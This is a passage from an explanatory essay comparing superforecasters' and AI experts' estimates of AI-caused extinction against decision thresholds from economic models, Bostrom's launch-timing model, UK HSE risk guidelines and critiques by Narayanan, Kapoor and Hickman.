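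Even small medical benefits raise the acceptable risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. With a γ of 3 and 10% growth, AI would have to cut the death rate by only about 2.3% to make the experts' 3% risk acceptable. That would add a little over two years to the model's life expectancy of 100.

These comparisons may understate how much the disagreement matters. The tournament asked for the overall chance that AI causes extinction, which includes futures in which nobody builds very powerful AI. Someone deciding whether to build it needs to know the risk if they go ahead. FRI's follow-up survey comes closer to that because it assumed AGI by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, though these figures may include other causes of extinction. On the standard assumption of γ = 2, the cut-off is 4.9%, so the decision would depend on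 which group was right.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. Giving more weight to the distant future could also lower them. With a γ of 3 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less reduces the cut-off from 2.6% to 0.9%. With no discounting, the cut-off is zero, so even the superforecasters' estimate would be too high to accept. But if AI also halves the death rate, reducing the discount raises the cut-off to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

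Jones cautioned in Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that none of these results were predictions or prescriptions. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers delaying the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a successful superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

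People alive today can expect to live about another 40 years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%, still 11 times the experts' estimate. For the choice between 0.38% and 3% to matter, a successful superintelligence would have to add somewhere between eight weeks and 15 months to the average life.

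Waiting for safety research could be better than launching immediately, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, delay pays only while the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, m₁ is the rate of 0.07% after a successful launch, and k measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk halves every year, k is 0.69 and the cut-off is 3.4%. Both groups' estimates are below that, so someone using either one would launch immediately. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, k is 2.3 and the cut-off is 1.04%. Someone using the superforecasters' estimate would still launch immediately, while someone using the experts' would wait five and a half months.

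That is also about the longest wait the experts' 3% can justify in this model, however fast safety research progresses. A longer wait is justified only if the starting risk is much higher. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 9.4 years.

This analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them could reverse the conclusion. If a ten-year pause halved the risk of extinction, about 22% of the people now alive would still die during the pause, at the model's death rate. That loss far outweighs the benefit of removing 0.19 or even 1.5 percentage points of risk.

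Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live would weigh the ten years lost to the pause against humanity's whole future. If every year is equally valuable, the disagreement between the two estimates matters only if a good future would last between about 660 and 5,250 years. The pause is worthwhile on both estimates if the future would be longer than that, and on neither if it would be shorter. For this decision, whose lives count and how long humanity could last may matter far more than which group of forecasters is right.

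### Limits on risk to the public

Unlike a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, most people have no say in whether someone builds superintelligence. Safety regulators set stricter limits on risks that people haven't chosen. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. It considers risks in the top band unacceptable whatever their benefits, except for rare special reasons. Risks in the bottom band are small enough to need little further action. HSE tolerates a risk in the middle band if it brings benefits and those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

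HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives guideline limits for a person's yearly chance of death. The table converts them to a risk over the 78 years to 2100 and compares them with the tournament's estimates:

| Guideline | Yearly limit | Over 78 years | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | above | above |
| New housing near a hazardous site | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | above | above |
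| Public, for society's wider benefit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.78% | below | above |
| Workers in dangerous jobs | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | below | below |

Extinction would kill practically everyone, so each person's chance of dying in it is about the same as the chance that it happens. Spread evenly over time, that chance is about 1 in 20,500 a year on the superforecasters' estimate and 1 in 2,600 on the experts'. The superforecasters' figure is about half the general limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, so HSE's approach would be to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. The experts' figure is nearly four times the limit, so by that guideline AI would have to become safer or stop.

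Neither group thought the risk was evenly spread over time. Even the experts' forecast is within the limit until 2030, averaging about 1 in 40,000 a year, but it exceeds it from then on. The superforecasters' forecast is below the limit throughout.

AI catastrophes that leave survivors would also add to each person's risk. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, including the 0.38% for extinction. If the other catastrophes killed more than about 23% of humanity on average, the total risk based on the superforecasters' figures would exceed the limit too, and the two groups would agree that AI was unacceptable.

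A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people face the danger together. HSE therefore has a separate guideline for a major industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This guideline limits how often the accident happens, not the risk to any one person. If 10,000 people live near the site and 50 of them would die, each person's yearly risk at the limit is one in a million, a hundredth of the 1 in 10,000 that HSE would otherwise tolerate.

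HSE treats such accidents more strictly for several reasons. Many small individual risks can add up to a total that the public won't accept, as the political reaction to a railway disaster can show. HSE also gives more weight to dangers that could affect future generations. It based the figure of 1 in 5,000 on Canvey Island, a group of industrial sites on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements.

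The experts' estimate of 1 in 2,600 a year is above the permitted frequency even for an accident that kills 50 people, while the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,500 a year is below it. But if the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the superforecasters' estimate also exceeds the limit for any accident that kills more than about 200 people. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, so both estimates would be millions of times too high.

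HSE says the guideline's figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam. Still, the comparison shows that the disagreement matters under HSE's limit on individual risk but wouldn't under a limit that became much stricter as the number of possible deaths grew.

### Using both estimates

An undecided person can combine the two estimates and compare the result with the cut-off. If w is the chance that the experts' figure is right, the combined risk is

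w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%

This is a weighted average. The geometric mean of the odds, its main rival in the dispute over pooling, gives lower numbers:

| Weight on the experts | Weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| 30% | 1.17% | 0.71% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 90% | 2.74% | 2.45% |

The $50 billion programme is justified if the risk is at least 1.04%. With equal weight on experts and superforecasters, the weighted average and the geometric mean are both above that threshold, though the geometric mean is only just above it. With 30% weight on the experts, only the weighted average is above it, and with 10%, neither is.

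It's often easier to start with the decision and work out what chance the experts' figure must have of being right to change it. Using the weighted average, the combined risk exceeds HSE's limit for the public once that chance is above about 15%. The threshold is 25% for the $50 billion programme and 57% for rejecting AI in Jones's model, with a γ of 3 and 10% growth. An undecided person only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below the relevant threshold.

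A regulator might treat the eightfold gap between two well-informed groups as itself a reason for caution, rather than average their estimates. HSE, for example, demands stricter precautions as uncertainty increases, especially if the harm would be irreversible, and sometimes gives more attention to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it is.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

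The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should use neither estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a reliable theory, or with personal judgement. Car insurers can use records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and the physics of collisions. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement.

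Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters were at or very near zero. A decision can therefore divide one group even when both medians fall on the same side of the cut-off. For example, both medians are below Jones's 4.9% cut-off, but at least a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more.

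A good forecasting record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1%. On questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. By the same calculation, it would still take over a million if the limit were 3%. So many forecasts are needed because luck on ordinary questions affects the scores much more than the small differences on rare events do. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions, but success at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

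Their other objection is that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on freely available AI models, for instance, would disadvantage people who might never accept the forecast behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions.

They also warn that taking even a 1% risk seriously could push governments towards drastic measures, such as vastly more safety spending or a halt to AI development. The calculations above support only part of that warning. A 1% risk can justify a great deal of spending, but in most of the cases Jones considers, it doesn't justify giving up AI.

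Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The $50 billion programme would be worth its cost under both groups' estimates if it also prevented $32 billion of damage from ordinary cyberattacks. With $50 billion of other benefits, it would cover its cost even if the risk of extinction were zero.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect powerful AI models to be widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence in addition to making the models themselves safe. They call society's resilience to harm the most neglected of these defences and say it must become central. The case for such measures does not depend much on whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is right, but someone who accepts the experts'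 estimate may think the measures fall well short of what is needed. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay makes a similar point, asking whether policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

The same reader points out that if no one can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) responds to that prediction by asking "by how much?" and to the idea of policies that suit a range of estimates by asking "what range?" Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and, before that, at FRI, argues that words such as "negligible" also express a probability, but less clearly.

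Hickman cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine as evidence that forecasts can help with unusual events. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still publishing predictions of no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example only weakly supports forecasts of extinction, because wars have many precedents and the question was resolved within weeks. Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger on the logic of decisions. A government that rejects the $50 billion programme because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1.04%, even if it refuses to name a number.

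Another reader pointed out a problem with using any of the tournament's numbers for policy. A government needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, but a forecast of extinction already includes the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Some superforecasters may have given low figures partly because they expected governments and companies to spend heavily on safety. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those figures as a reason not to spend the money.

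The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner has tried to work out the probabilities that existing policies imply. In a talk that Reason magazine reported, he put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year to prevent one, which implied a yearly chance of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher.

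The same calculation for AI uses the $1.8 billion in safety grants expected for 2026 and a loss of $4.8 quadrillion if all Americans died. It gives a yearly risk of 1 in 2.7 million, far below either group's estimate. But Posner's method assumes the money would remove the whole risk. If the grants removed only a thousandth of it, the spending would break even at a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,700, almost exactly the experts' estimate.
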